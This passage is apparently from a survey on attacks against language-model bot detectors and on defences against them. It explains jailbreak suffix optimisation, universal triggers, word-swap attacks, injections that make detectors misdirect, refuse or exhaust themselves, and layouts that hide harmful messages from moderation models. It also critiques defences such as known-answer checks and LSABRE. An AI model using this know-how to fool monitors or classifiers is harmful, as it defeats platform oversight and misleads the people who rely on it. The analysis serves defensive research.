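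The biggest practical difference is that bot operators get less feedback than spammers. A spammer with a test account can see whether the filter blocks each message, but bot operators usually have only suspensions to learn from, and Twitter suspended very few of the bots in the 2017 study. When Cresci and colleagues checked after several years, 95.2%, 96.1% and 99.6% of the accounts in the three groups of bots were still on Twitter, compared with 96.5% of genuine accounts. An operator who compared two posting styles would have learned almost nothing from so few suspensions, but would also have had little reason to change styles. These figures are old, and they don't show whether Twitter failed to detect the bots or decided not to act.

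### Simulating the next generation of bots

A platform can also simulate the attacker's next move and use the result to improve its detector. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to the order of an account's actions. It represented each account's history as a sequence of 2,000 tweets, replies and retweets. An existing detector looked for the long identical stretches that bots running the same script tend to share.

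The team used a genetic algorithm, which made random changes and kept those that made the group's shared stretches of actions more like those of real people. The changes altered single actions or exchanged stretches between accounts. After 20,000 rounds, an overall measure of similarity within the simulated group was only 3% above the human value.

The existing detector caught 86% of ordinary bots but only 21% of the simulated ones, and its F1 score fell from 0.923 to 0.298. This is to be expected, because the algorithm had optimised the pattern that the detector used. Another detector did slightly better on the simulated bots than on the ordinary ones, with an F1 of 0.480 instead of 0.435, although the paper counts it among the detectors that failed. It was little better than chance even on ordinary bots. A similar attack might also affect TRACE-Bot, which uses similar sequences, but would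 not affect a detector that ignores the order of actions.

The simulated bots had a weakness in that they mixed the three actions almost evenly, while people favour some over others. The researchers measured how even the mix was using entropy, which is 1 for a perfectly even mix. The bots averaged about 1 and people 0.8. Cresci and colleagues argue that detectors should include this measure, but they didn't test one that does.

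It may also be a poor guide to real bots. The algorithm started from sequences of 1,000 tweets, 500 replies and 500 retweets, a mix that already has an entropy of 0.95, so the high value could come largely from the researchers' starting point. An operator who began with copies of real people's histories would start near 0.8, and a detector trained to look for high entropy would miss those bots.

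## What was taken from attacks on image classifiers

From 2013 onwards, researchers developed attacks on image classifiers that others later adapted to language models. Most of these attacks rely on many tiny changes that nobody notices, which a bot operator can't make to a post.

### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it choose a particular wrong label. They called the altered images adversarial examples. For an image x and a wrong label l, the problem is to

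minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

where f is the classifier, r is the change to the pixels and ‖r‖ is its size. Every pixel must also stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

They could only solve this approximately, but they found a barely visible change for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled a series of altered pictures as ostriches. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise of about 1 per pixel, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51% correctly classified.

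Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation and a much faster attack. Their gradient-sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here η is the change to the image, and J measures the error of a model with parameters θ on an image x whose correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the error changes with each pixel, and "sign" reduces each rate to +1 or −1.

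The arithmetic is simplest for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the attack shifts the total by ε × m × n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. With an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 8/255 to each input, the shift is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

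An image that scored +0.5 for "cat" would now score −0.46, which would flip the label if the threshold were zero. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.02. More inputs make the attack stronger without making any single change more visible.

In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the altered ones. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These tests used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, so people could see the changes but still read the digits.

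The method works, but the explanation behind it is doubtful. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the path to an adversarial image crossed many separate linear regions, which contradicts it. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, and theorists are still working on the problem, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

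### Why posts are different

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. If a detector counted words, the gradient-sign method would call for adding 0.03 of an occurrence of some words and removing 0.03 of others. A language model turns words into lists of numbers, which an attacker could adjust slightly, but the adjusted numbers usually wouldn't correspond to any word. In Katyal's experiment, changing a classifier's text features directly did far more damage than editing the posts.

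People can also see any word that an operator changes. Replacing a letter with one from another alphabet that looks the same is the closest thing to an invisible change, but ordinary text clean-up can undo it.

An attack preserves an image's content if ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel, is small. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after each pixel changes by 3%. Text has no equivalent limit, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete paraphrase can preserve it.

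A bot detector takes a whole account as input. If an account has 200 posts of 20 words each, an operator who swaps one word in each of ten posts changes 0.25% of the text and none of the account's history. In the linear calculation, n would include only the inputs that the operator can change.

### Swapping words

*HotFlip* (2017) adapted gradient-based attacks to text. One of its authors, Daniel Lowd, had earlier worked on good-word attacks against spam filters. *HotFlip* attacked a classifier that reads text character by character, and in some cases changing a single character was enough to make it misclassify the text.

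*OutFlip* (2021) gives a version of the method for whole words. It represents each position in a sentence as a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word that is there and a 0 for all the others. Replacing word a with word b changes two entries, so the estimated change in the model's error, L, is

change(a → b) = ∂L/∂x(b) − ∂L/∂x(a).

Suppose a detector correctly labels an account as a bot. If the gradient of the error is −0.4 for a word in one of the account's posts and +0.3 for a possible replacement, the swap should raise the error by about 0.7. One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible swap, and the attacker picks the best replacement that has a similar meaning and the same part of speech. The estimate may be badly wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and replacing a word is a large one. According to the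 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), HotFlip uses a beam search to find several swaps that work together, keeping a few of the most promising combinations at each step.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that does not require access to the model's gradients. TextFooler removes each word in turn to measure how much it affects the model's score, then replaces the most important words with near-synonyms until the label changes. Its main target was BERT, the language encoder on which RoBERTa is based.

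In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used BERT to attack classifiers built on BERT. BERT generated replacement words that fitted the surrounding sentence. They reported that the altered texts were fluent and kept their meaning, and that the attack succeeded more often than earlier ones while changing fewer words.

A word that fits the sentence may still have the wrong meaning. "Cheap" and "expensive" both fit in front of "phone", but a bot that advertises phones can use only one of them. Waghela (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, criticises BERT-Attack for neglecting similarity of meaning and for using a fixed limit on changes. Another attack, in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020), succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model and dataset tested and made at least 30% fewer grammatical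 errors than TextFooler. Some of its replacements still weren't synonyms.

These attacks would also be slow on a whole account. TextFooler would have to query the detector about 4,000 times to rank 4,000 words by importance. Each query would include almost the whole account, so the detector would process about 16 million words before the attack replaced any. HotFlip needs far fewer calculations but works only on a model whose parameters the operator has.

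No published study appears to have tested word swapping against an LLM-based bot detector. *Breaking BERT* (2025) comes closest in its data, which are tweets, but it attacks a sentiment classifier. Word swapping is probably obsolete for bot operators, because a language model can rewrite an entire post in one step.

### One string for every input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string that would work on any input. The attacker searches for the string t that minimises

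average of L(wrong label, f(t ⊕ x)) over many texts x.

The search needs a model's gradients, but the attacker can then reuse the resulting string, or trigger, without further calculation. In one test, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Adding a trigger reduced the model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the sentence did follow. The triggers also worked on models that hadn't been used in the search.

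A universal trigger, unlike a backdoor, exploits a weakness the model already has. Wallace and colleagues found that some of their triggers worked because the models had learned biases in the training data. A search for triggers against a detector tuned on TwiBot-20 might find text that imitates the verification field, because every verified account in that dataset is labeled "human".

Many early triggers were strings of unrelated words, which simple rules can easily detect, according to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026). *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reported triggers that looked natural to people and still worked. A text search could still find a natural phrase that many accounts used, just as it could find a shared injection.

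Prompt injection is the nearest equivalent in bot detection. In each test, Orenstein and Birman also added the same text to every bot, but they wrote it by hand and needed no gradients. An injection works because the model follows instructions, whereas a universal trigger can work on a classifier that never learned to follow any, so teaching a detector to ignore instructions in posts might not protect it from universal triggers.

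*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to chatbots that refuse harmful requests. The attack program adds a string to the end of the request, then improves the string in steps. Each step uses gradients to choose promising replacements for parts of the string, tests some of them, and keeps the one that makes a compliant reply most likely.

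Zou and colleagues measured success by searching the replies for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses the same rule and lists about 30 phrases, including apologies and "I cannot". A reply without any of them counted as a success, even if it was nonsense. Bot detection has a clearer criterion, because the attacker wants the single word "Human". That should also make the string easier to optimise, since the program only has to raise the probability of one short answer.

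Orenstein and Birman cite this attack but didn't test it. Their detector's prompt puts the closing question after the account's data, so the string would not be at the end of the prompt. The operator would also have to optimise the string on a surrogate model and hope that it transferred to the detector.

### Surrogates and transfer

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by giving the adversarial examples made for one digit classifier to five others. The examples fooled the classifier they were made for 100% of the time, while the others misclassified between 2% and 87.1% of them. Some of these errors were not caused by the attack. One classifier misclassified 22.7% of the adversarial examples made for another, but it had already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

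Larger changes transferred better between networks. Examples made for one network produced an error rate of 5.9% on another that had trained on different images. Enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate to 43%. This helps bot operators, who don't need to keep their changes small.

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues later turned transfer into a practical black-box attack. The attacker gets the target model to label some inputs, trains a surrogate on those labels, and uses the surrogate to prepare adversarial examples. Bot operators can copy only the last step, because platforms don't label accounts on request. They have to use an open model or train the surrogate on public data, as Feng and colleagues did for repeated revision and RoBCtrl did with a graph network.

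Orenstein and Birman's rewriting tests allow a rough comparison with the image results. The table shows the share of bots that each detector missed, averaged over the four rewriting strategies.

| Model that rewrote the posts | Llama missed | Gemma missed | Mistral missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 14% | 96% |
| Mistral | 23% | 81% | 98% |
| Llama | 19% | 68% | 96% |
| Gemma | 7% | 65% | 82% |

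Mistral's rewrites were the most effective against every detector, and Gemma's were the least effective, even against the Gemma detector. If rewrites behaved like adversarial images, each model's rewrites should have done the most damage to its own detector. Mistral's lead over Llama is small against the Llama detector and could come from differences between runs, but its lead over Gemma is 16 points against both working detectors.

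The likely reason is that three of the four strategies ask a model to make posts sound more human without checking the result against any detector, so the table mainly compares how well the models write. The fourth, repeated revision, does use a classifier's score, but it also showed no clear advantage for a model attacking itself.

Mistral's weakness as a detector needn't affect how it writes. Similarly, the least accurate of Szegedy and colleagues' six classifiers produced the examples that transferred best to four of the other five. Those examples also contained the largest changes, at 0.14 per pixel compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the others. Mistral may also have changed the posts more than the other models did. When Orenstein and Birman asked models to recognise rewritten posts, Mistral's were the easiest to spot, which fits this explanation. However, they didn't measure the size of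 the changes.

For an operator, a model's accuracy at detecting bots is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for rewriting text. A platform that tests its detector only against rewrites by the same model could also underestimate the damage that rewriting can do.

### Repeated queries and backdoors

Attacks by repeated queries suit image classifiers that answer customers within seconds. An attack on a platform's bot detector that needed 1,000 answers, half of them "bot", could use up all 500 accounts in the earlier example. Such attacks are therefore realistic mainly on a surrogate model. Systems that check individual posts are more exposed, because the bot operator can quickly see whether a post has appeared.

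Backdoors also became widely known through image classifiers. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a street sign classifier to mistake a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Trigger phrases play the sticker's role in the experiments with language models. But Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the model and chooses the labels, which a bot operator normally can't do.

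### Text that people can read and moderation systems misread

Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, came closer to the original image attack. They looked for changes that hide a message from moderation systems but leave it readable to people. Their attack scatters the words of a harmful sentence through a friendly review and makes them stand out with spacing and visual emphasis. A reader sees the emphasised words as a group, but a moderation system mainly processes the text in order and loses much of the visual information.

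The layouts were chosen in two rounds of surveys with 370 participants, then tested on 13 moderation systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the best layout, 92% of participants recognised the harmful message. With a single attempt per text, none of the ten systems in the main comparison detected more than 17% of the texts in any category of harm. Before the attack, the same systems had detected between 45% and 100%.

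When the attacker could try up to three layouts, the reported detection rate fell below 1%, and at least 86% of participants still recognised the message. Three attempts are enough because the probabilities of failure multiply. If each attempt had an independent 83% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. But four older classifiers, related to BERT, still detected 12–16% of the texts after three attempts.

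TextFooler and two similar older attacks evaded the 13 systems only 5–63% of the time. Even these rates overstate the attacks' effect, because the systems had missed some of the harmful texts before any attack. Judging by the detection rates for each category, which are available for ten of the systems, the attacks raised the evasion rate by about ten percentage points or less.

Adding harmless words, a step that resembles a good-word attack, contributed more to the new attack's success than visual emphasis did. Perspective API, a Google service that scores toxic comments, missed roughly 28% of the original texts. It missed about 70% when the researchers mixed in the review without visual emphasis, and 99% when they added the emphasis.

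The recognition rates are probably higher than they would be on a real platform, where someone scrolling through a feed might miss the message. Participants knew they were looking for harmful language, and the team removed people who answered too quickly. But the participants reported harmful content in only about 3% of harmless texts, so they weren't simply guessing.

Nobody has tested this attack on a bot detector. Unlike rewriting, it would keep the original message visible to readers. But a moderation system judges whether a post is harmful, while a bot detector judges whether software runs the account, so hiding a sales pitch would remove only one sign of automation. A timeline full of oddly formatted reviews would add another. Short posts also leave little room for the harmless text, and the attack wouldn't hide a link that readers need to click.

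### How well each method carries over

The table shows what each method changes, what evidence there is from bot detection, and which of the method's original advantages a bot operator would lose.

| Method | Original domain | What the attacker changes | Evidence in bot detection | What failed to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign attack | Images | Every pixel, slightly | Katyal's direct changes to text features, AUC 0.842 to 0.466 | Changes too small to see; the altered features may match no real post |
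| Word substitution | Text classification, after image attacks | A few characters or words | None found; rewriting whole posts is the nearest equivalent | Small changes that preserve meaning; reasonable cost on a long account |
| Universal triggers | Text classification and reading comprehension | One string added to any input | Similar in form to Orenstein and Birman's injections, which were handwritten | Stealth, because a search can find a repeated string |
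| Optimised suffixes | Chatbots that refuse harmful requests | A string after the request | None found | Position at the end of the prompt; the test for refusal phrases |
| Surrogates and transfer | Images | An input prepared on another model | Repeated revision, RoBCtrl and the comparison of three writers | Labels from the target; in the rewriting tests, a clear advantage against the model's own detector |
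| Repeated queries | Images, then text | The input, after each answer | None found against a platform's detector | Fast, cheap answers |
| Backdoor triggers | Images of street signs | Training examples and labels | None found; tests on other language-model tasks | Control over the labels |
| Visual hiding | Moderation of harmful text | Layout and emphasis | None found; tests on 13 moderation systems | A verdict on one post, since the bot detector sees the whole account |

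## Defences and how far their test results can be trusted

Most of the defences tested on LLM-based bot detectors consist of extra text in the prompt. A platform can add them to any model without training it. But they only work if the model follows the added text and ignores any instructions from the account's operator, and injections succeed because models do this unreliably. Orenstein and Birman tested eleven techniques, nearly all of this kind, and combined the best of them into a system called LSABRE.

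### Marking the data and repeating the task

Delimiters are tags or random strings placed around the account's data to show the model where it begins and ends. A repeated instruction restates the task after the data. A third technique is to warn the model in advance that malicious users may try to change its task, and to instruct it to do the original task anyway.

Orenstein and Birman added these to their other defences and report that the additions consistently helped, but give no separate figures for them. The exhaustion attack hid nearly every bot from Llama even though the detector's prompt repeated the instruction, so repetition alone is a weak defence.

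Liu and colleagues tested each technique separately on GPT-4. Spam detection is the closest of their seven tasks to bot detection. The table shows how well GPT-4 performed the attacker's task when the message contained the strongest handwritten attack, and how accurately it classified messages without an attack.

| Defence | Score on the attacker's task | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
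| None | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Delimiters | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Repeated instruction | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Advance warning about changes to the task | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrasing the message first | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Breaking words into unusual pieces | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The advance warning did almost nothing when the task was to summarise a text (0.75 to 0.73), though it seems to give good protection for little effort here. Paraphrasing would suit a bot detector badly because it replaces the account's own wording with a language model's, which removes evidence about bots and could make people's posts look machine-written. Orenstein and Birman left paraphrasing out because it reduces accuracy on clean data.

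### Warning the model about tampering

Orenstein and Birman's own defence, which they call self-examination, adds a warning to the prompt that someone may have rewritten the posts or inserted instructions. The model still answers "Bot" or "Human". One version contains only the warning, another adds examples of altered posts, and another lists typical signs, such as repetitive phrasing, a formal tone or a sudden change of topic.

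The warnings were tested only against zero-shot rewrites, so it is unknown how well they would work against Mistral's feature-guided rewrites, which hid more bots from Llama and Gemma than any other set. The table averages the results over the three models that wrote the rewrites.

| Prompt | Llama TPR | Llama FPR | Gemma TPR | Gemma FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.770 | 0.150 | 0.340 | 0.064 |
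| Warning only | 0.951 | 0.365 | 0.424 | 0.162 |
| Warning with examples | 0.928 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.064 |
| Warning with typical signs | 0.916 | 0.213 | 0.184 | 0.060 |

The plain warning mainly made Llama more likely to flag any account, bot or human. Among 1,000 bots and 1,000 people, it caught 181 more bots but wrongly flagged 215 more people. The list of signs did better, catching 146 more bots and wrongly flagging 63 more people. But on a platform where 5% of accounts are bots, that would mean about seven more bots caught and 60 more people flagged per 1,000 accounts. Both longer warnings made the Gemma detector worse at catching rewritten bots.

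Against injections, the results for Llama vary much more. Each cell gives the share of bots caught, followed by the share of people flagged.

| Defence | Misdirection | Refusal | Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 / 0.177 | 0.314 / 0.177 | 0.019 / 0.177 |
| Warning only | 0.126 / 0.338 | 0.092 / 0.991 | 0.781 / 0.337 |
| Warning with examples | 0.394 / 0.126 | 0.009 / 0.961 | 0.054 / 0.865 |
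| Warning with typical signs | 0.560 / 0.118 | 0.902 / 0.118 | 0.696 / 0.118 |
| Known-answer check | 0.407 / 0.140 | 0.993 / 0.028 | 0.974 / 0.031 |

Some of these numbers are suspect. In the undefended tests, only the bots carried injections. If that was also true here, the share of people flagged as bots should be the same across each row, as it is for the list of signs. With the plain warning, it jumps from 0.338 to 0.991. The accuracy in that cell is 0.05 on a balanced set, where guessing would give 0.5. A detector can only be wrong that often if it separates the two groups almost perfectly but swaps their labels. Either the model or the scoring script swapped them, so this result isn't evidence that the warning is harmful.

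The list of signs is the most believable success, because it helped against all three injections without raising the false positive rate. That success didn't carry over to Gemma, which still caught only 3 of 1,000 bots under misdirection and 26 under exhaustion.

### The known-answer check

A known-answer check asks the model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the account data that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the string, it has probably followed an instruction in the data instead. Liu and colleagues found that on GPT-4 this check missed 5% of the strongest handwritten attacks in spam detection and raised no false alarms.

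In Orenstein and Birman's tests, Llama with the check had an accuracy of 0.983 under the refusal injection and 0.972 under exhaustion. Llama's accuracy with no attack was only 0.908. Cancelling an attack should return a detector to its normal accuracy, not raise it above that level.

The probable explanation, which is an inference, is that the injection gave away the label. If only bots carried injections, a system that treated every failed check as a "bot" verdict could be right about all of them without judging a single post. Orenstein and Birman don't explain how a failed check becomes a verdict, but two of their results fit this reading:

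- The share of people that Llama flagged fell from 17.7% to about 3%. When Llama used the check only to look for injections, it raised a false alarm on 2.3% of unaltered accounts, which is nearly the same.
- With the check in place, Gemma and Mistral flagged between 96% and 99% of people. As injection detectors, they also raised false alarms on 92% and 99% of unaltered accounts, perhaps because these small models lose track of the string when the input is long.

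Another discrepancy is that Llama's check found only 13% of the exhaustion injections when used as an injection detector, yet Llama correctly labelled 97% of the bots that carried them. The two prompts may have differed, or part of the improvement may be real.

Putting the same injections into human accounts would show whether the detector is detecting bots or injections. If it labels those accounts "bot", it is detecting injections. A platform may still want that, because an instruction to the detector is a good reason to look at an account more closely. But such a detector wouldn't help against operators who only rewrite their posts, and it would flag people who put an instruction in their profile as a joke.

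*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) shows that known-answer detection also has a structural weakness that an attacker who expects this defence can exploit.

### Looking for altered accounts first

A platform can also ask a model whether anyone has tampered with an account before asking whether the account is a bot. Llama, prompted with a simple question, detected 80–92% of accounts with rewritten posts, depending on which model had rewritten them, but also flagged 37% of unaltered accounts. Mistral, given a list of typical signs, detected 96% of the accounts it had rewritten itself but only 36% of those Llama had rewritten, hardly more than the 33% of unaltered accounts it flagged. A platform doesn't know which model an operator used, and some of the rewritten posts it finds will belong to people rather than bots.

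With the simple question, Llama detected 98% of the misdirection injections, 30% of the exhaustion injections and 0.1% of the refusal injections, and it wrongly flagged 12% of unaltered accounts. The checking model has to read an injection to detect it, so one that makes the detector refuse its task may well make the checker refuse too.

### How LSABRE works

Since no single defence covered every attack, Orenstein and Birman combined several in three layers:

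1. In the detection layer, several models with different prompts read the account in parallel and vote on whether someone has tampered with it.
2. In the prevention layer, accounts that the vote marks as suspicious get a prompt with added warnings or checks. Other accounts skip this layer.
3. In the classification layer, the detector answers "Bot" or "Human".

In the notation for prompts used earlier,

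verdict = detector(prompt with defences) if the vote finds tampering, and detector(ordinary prompt) otherwise.

LSABRE also returns a score for the likelihood of tampering. The detection layer alone needs at least five combinations of model and prompt, and each reads the account's whole history, so classifying an account takes several times as much computation as before. The description doesn't specify how many votes are needed to mark an account or how the defences in the second layer combine into one prompt.

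| Condition | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.129 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.725 | 0.561 | 0.111 |
| Attack, LSABRE | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.130 |

On these figures, LSABRE recovers most of the lost accuracy. The operator with 500 accounts would expect about 220 to pass without it and about 73 with it. Without an attack, about 36 would pass.

### What the three rows compare

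The two undefended rows are averages for Llama and Gemma. Orenstein and Birman left Mistral out because it was so poor at the task. The attacked row is exactly the mean of the 24 results for these two models under rewriting, so it includes no injections.

Orenstein and Birman don't state which attacks LSABRE faced. In their *Poster*, they report that Llama with the list of typical signs reached about 82% accuracy on the same mix of attacks, with an FPR of about 0.17. Averaging that defence's published results over the three sets of rewrites and the three injections gives an accuracy of 0.826 and an FPR of 0.165, so LSABRE probably faced rewrites and injections in equal shares.

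If so, the comparison understates LSABRE's gain. On such a mix, the two undefended models would have averaged about 0.60 accuracy, not 0.725, so the gain would be 26 points instead of 14. LSABRE's lead over a single Llama model with one good warning would be about four points, which is modest for the extra computing.

The conclusion is much less favourable if LSABRE faced only rewrites. Llama alone, with no defence, averaged about 0.85 under rewriting, so LSABRE would have improved on Llama, the better of the two models, by less than two points. Most of the apparent recovery would come from no longer including Gemma in the average.

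Another problem is that Orenstein and Birman apparently chose and tested LSABRE's parts on the same accounts. They picked the parts that had done best in the earlier tests, and they describe only one sample of 2,000 accounts, with no separate set for the final test. Some parts will have done well on those accounts partly by chance.

LSABRE's developers also seem to have chosen its components to counter the same attacks it was later tested against. One component is for exhaustion, another for refusal and another for misdirection. Testing LSABRE on new accounts with the same three injected texts wouldn't show whether it can handle a different one.

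At least one component of the detection layer contributes very little. The layer includes Gemma's known-answer check because it flagged 97% of exhaustion injections, but the check also flagged 92% of unaltered accounts, so it votes "tampered" on almost every account.

The table also has no row for LSABRE on unaltered bots. Most bots on a platform may not be attacking the detector, and a defence that protected against rare attacks but missed more of the ordinary bots could leave the platform worse off.

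### A million accounts

Orenstein and Birman consider an FPR of about 13% low and suitable for industrial use. Whether it is depends on how many accounts are bots. The share of flagged accounts that really are bots, called precision, is

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of bots among all accounts. In the test set p was 0.5, and LSABRE's precision was about 87%.

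Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 5% of them are bots. LSABRE would catch 0.855 × 50,000 = 42,750 bots and miss 7,250. It would also flag 0.13 × 950,000 = 123,500 people. Only 26% of the 166,250 flagged accounts would be bots. The platform couldn't suspend accounts on that basis, and checking all the flagged accounts by hand at one minute each would take almost 2,800 hours.

For nine out of ten flagged accounts to be bots, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.5%, one twenty-sixth of LSABRE's, with the same true positive rate. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every bot is as easy to catch as those in TwiBot-20.

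### Attackers who know the defence

Orenstein and Birman claim in their abstract that LSABRE keeps its accuracy under "strong adaptive adversarial attacks". An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. They report only attacks developed against detectors without LSABRE, and none redesigned against it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. Most of these defences had stopped almost every attack in their original tests.

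*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on assistants that use tools to carry out tasks. On one small model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker could watch the results and revise the text, worked 41.8% of the time on average. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable.

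Bot operators get less feedback from a platform than those attackers did. But Orenstein and Birman have published LSABRE's code, so if a platform used it unchanged, an operator could run an exact copy and revise an attack as often as necessary.

An operator would also choose the attack that works best, so averages over attacks are misleading. With the list of typical signs, Llama caught 72% of bots on average over the three injections but only 56% under misdirection, the most effective of the three. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that an attacker needs only one attack to succeed.

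### Defences outside the prompt

A bot detector can rely less on text that the operator writes. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, observes that the defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use properties that an attacker can't easily change, such as where the text came from. For a bot detector, these include account age, a long posting history and coordination with other accounts. In Katyal's experiment, editing the posts did not affect the classifier that read account history. A platform could have a separate program assess this evidence, so that no text in a post could influence the assessment.

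Costly evidence has limits too. Operators can buy old accounts, and BoCloak got past graph detectors by copying bots that had already escaped.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* also describes disagreement between models as hard to manipulate. That is less convincing here because a second model nearly always repeated the first one's mistake in Yao and colleagues' tests. Those tests also showed why an alarm based on the model's confidence is a poor substitute.

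Adversarial training adds altered accounts with their correct labels to the detector's training data. Trokhymovych and colleagues did something similar when they trained classifiers on generated imitations of real users. Another team, He and colleagues, explains that a large number of examples is not enough, because an attack program rewarded only for success keeps repeating one trick that works, and the model then trains on thousands of versions of that trick. They gave their program an extra reward for approaches that its earlier successes didn't cover. After this training, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the averages for two models were 2.9% and 3.8%. The designers ran these tests themselves, and no other team's attack on the method was included.

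If a language model rewrote only the bot accounts in the training data, the detector could learn that polished text means "bot", so its builder would have to alter human accounts as well. Simulated future bots, like those in Cresci and colleagues' experiment, can cover kinds of attack missing from the real data, but they also carry traces of how the researchers made them.

Developers can also train a model to separate instructions from data. Jia and colleagues tested three such methods:

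- StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separate, marked parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the instruction.
- SecAlign shows the model a good and a bad response to the same attacked input and trains it to prefer the good one.
- Instruction Hierarchy trains the model to give some sources priority over others.

All three defences remained vulnerable to known attacks, and even more vulnerable to adaptive ones. StruQ and SecAlign also made the models noticeably worse at general tasks, though this would matter less for a bot detector, which does only one task. Liu and colleagues describe a more radical option called Jatmo, which starts from a model that has never learned to follow instructions and trains it for a single task. Jatmo would suit a bot detector, although nobody appears to have tried it.

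None of this training helps when a post contains false evidence instead of an instruction. The method of He and colleagues, for example, teaches the model to check whether its next action serves the user's task. When the task is to decide whether an account is a bot, "human" is always a legitimate answer, so it would pass this check even if false evidence had led the model to it.

Ordinary code can enforce some rules better than a model can. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine ways of protecting secrets in a model's prompt. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a program that checked replies before users saw them leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. That program had the secrets to check against, but a program checking a bot detector's replies can't determine whether "Human" is the right answer.

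To defend against poisoning, a platform can record the source of each label, so that it can remove labels that came from a dishonest source. It should also keep its own copy of the model's files and check that they haven't changed.

Human review and appeals protect people the detector flags by mistake. Reviewers should read the account itself, because an injection can distort a model's summary of it. Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they recognised newer bots only as often as the users in the experiment that Cresci reports (24%), they would confirm about 10,000 of the 42,750 bots in the example above. Bot operators can appeal too, and an operator who wins learns which account fooled the reviewers. If the platform reuses the outcome as training data, it also adds a wrong label.

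| Defence | Threat it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that is costly to fake | Rewritten posts and profiles | Bought accounts; copies of bots that escaped |
| Adversarial training | Attacks like those in the training data | New kinds of attack |
| Training to separate instructions from data | Prompt injection | False evidence; adaptive injections |
| Checking replies in code | Refusals and endless replies | A wrong "Human" |
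| Records of data sources, fixed model files | Poisoned labels and stored examples; later tampering with the model | Correctly labelled poison; backdoors already in a downloaded model |
| Human review and appeals | False accusations, including those an attacker provokes | Bots that fool people; too many cases to review |

### A protocol for a sound test

He and colleagues require a defence to stop the attacker's task, to complete the user's task during an attack and to work normally without one. Jia and colleagues add that researchers should vary the attacks and report error rates at the threshold that a system would really use, because a good AUC can hide a useless threshold. For a bot detector, a test could proceed like this:

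1. **State the attacker.** Write down what the operator wants, knows, can change and can spend, and how much feedback the platform gives.
2. **Split the accounts.** Use one set to choose the defences, another to set thresholds and a third, which nobody has looked at, for the final test. Include accounts from after the model's training data ends.
3. **Hold back some attacks.** The final test should include injected texts and rewriting models that played no part in choosing the defence.
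4. **Freeze the system.** Run the clean, attacked and defended tests on the same model files in the same session, and repeat the clean run to measure drift.
5. **Alter people's accounts too.** Test bots and humans both with and without the injection or rewrite. This shows whether the defence recognises bots or only recognises tampering.
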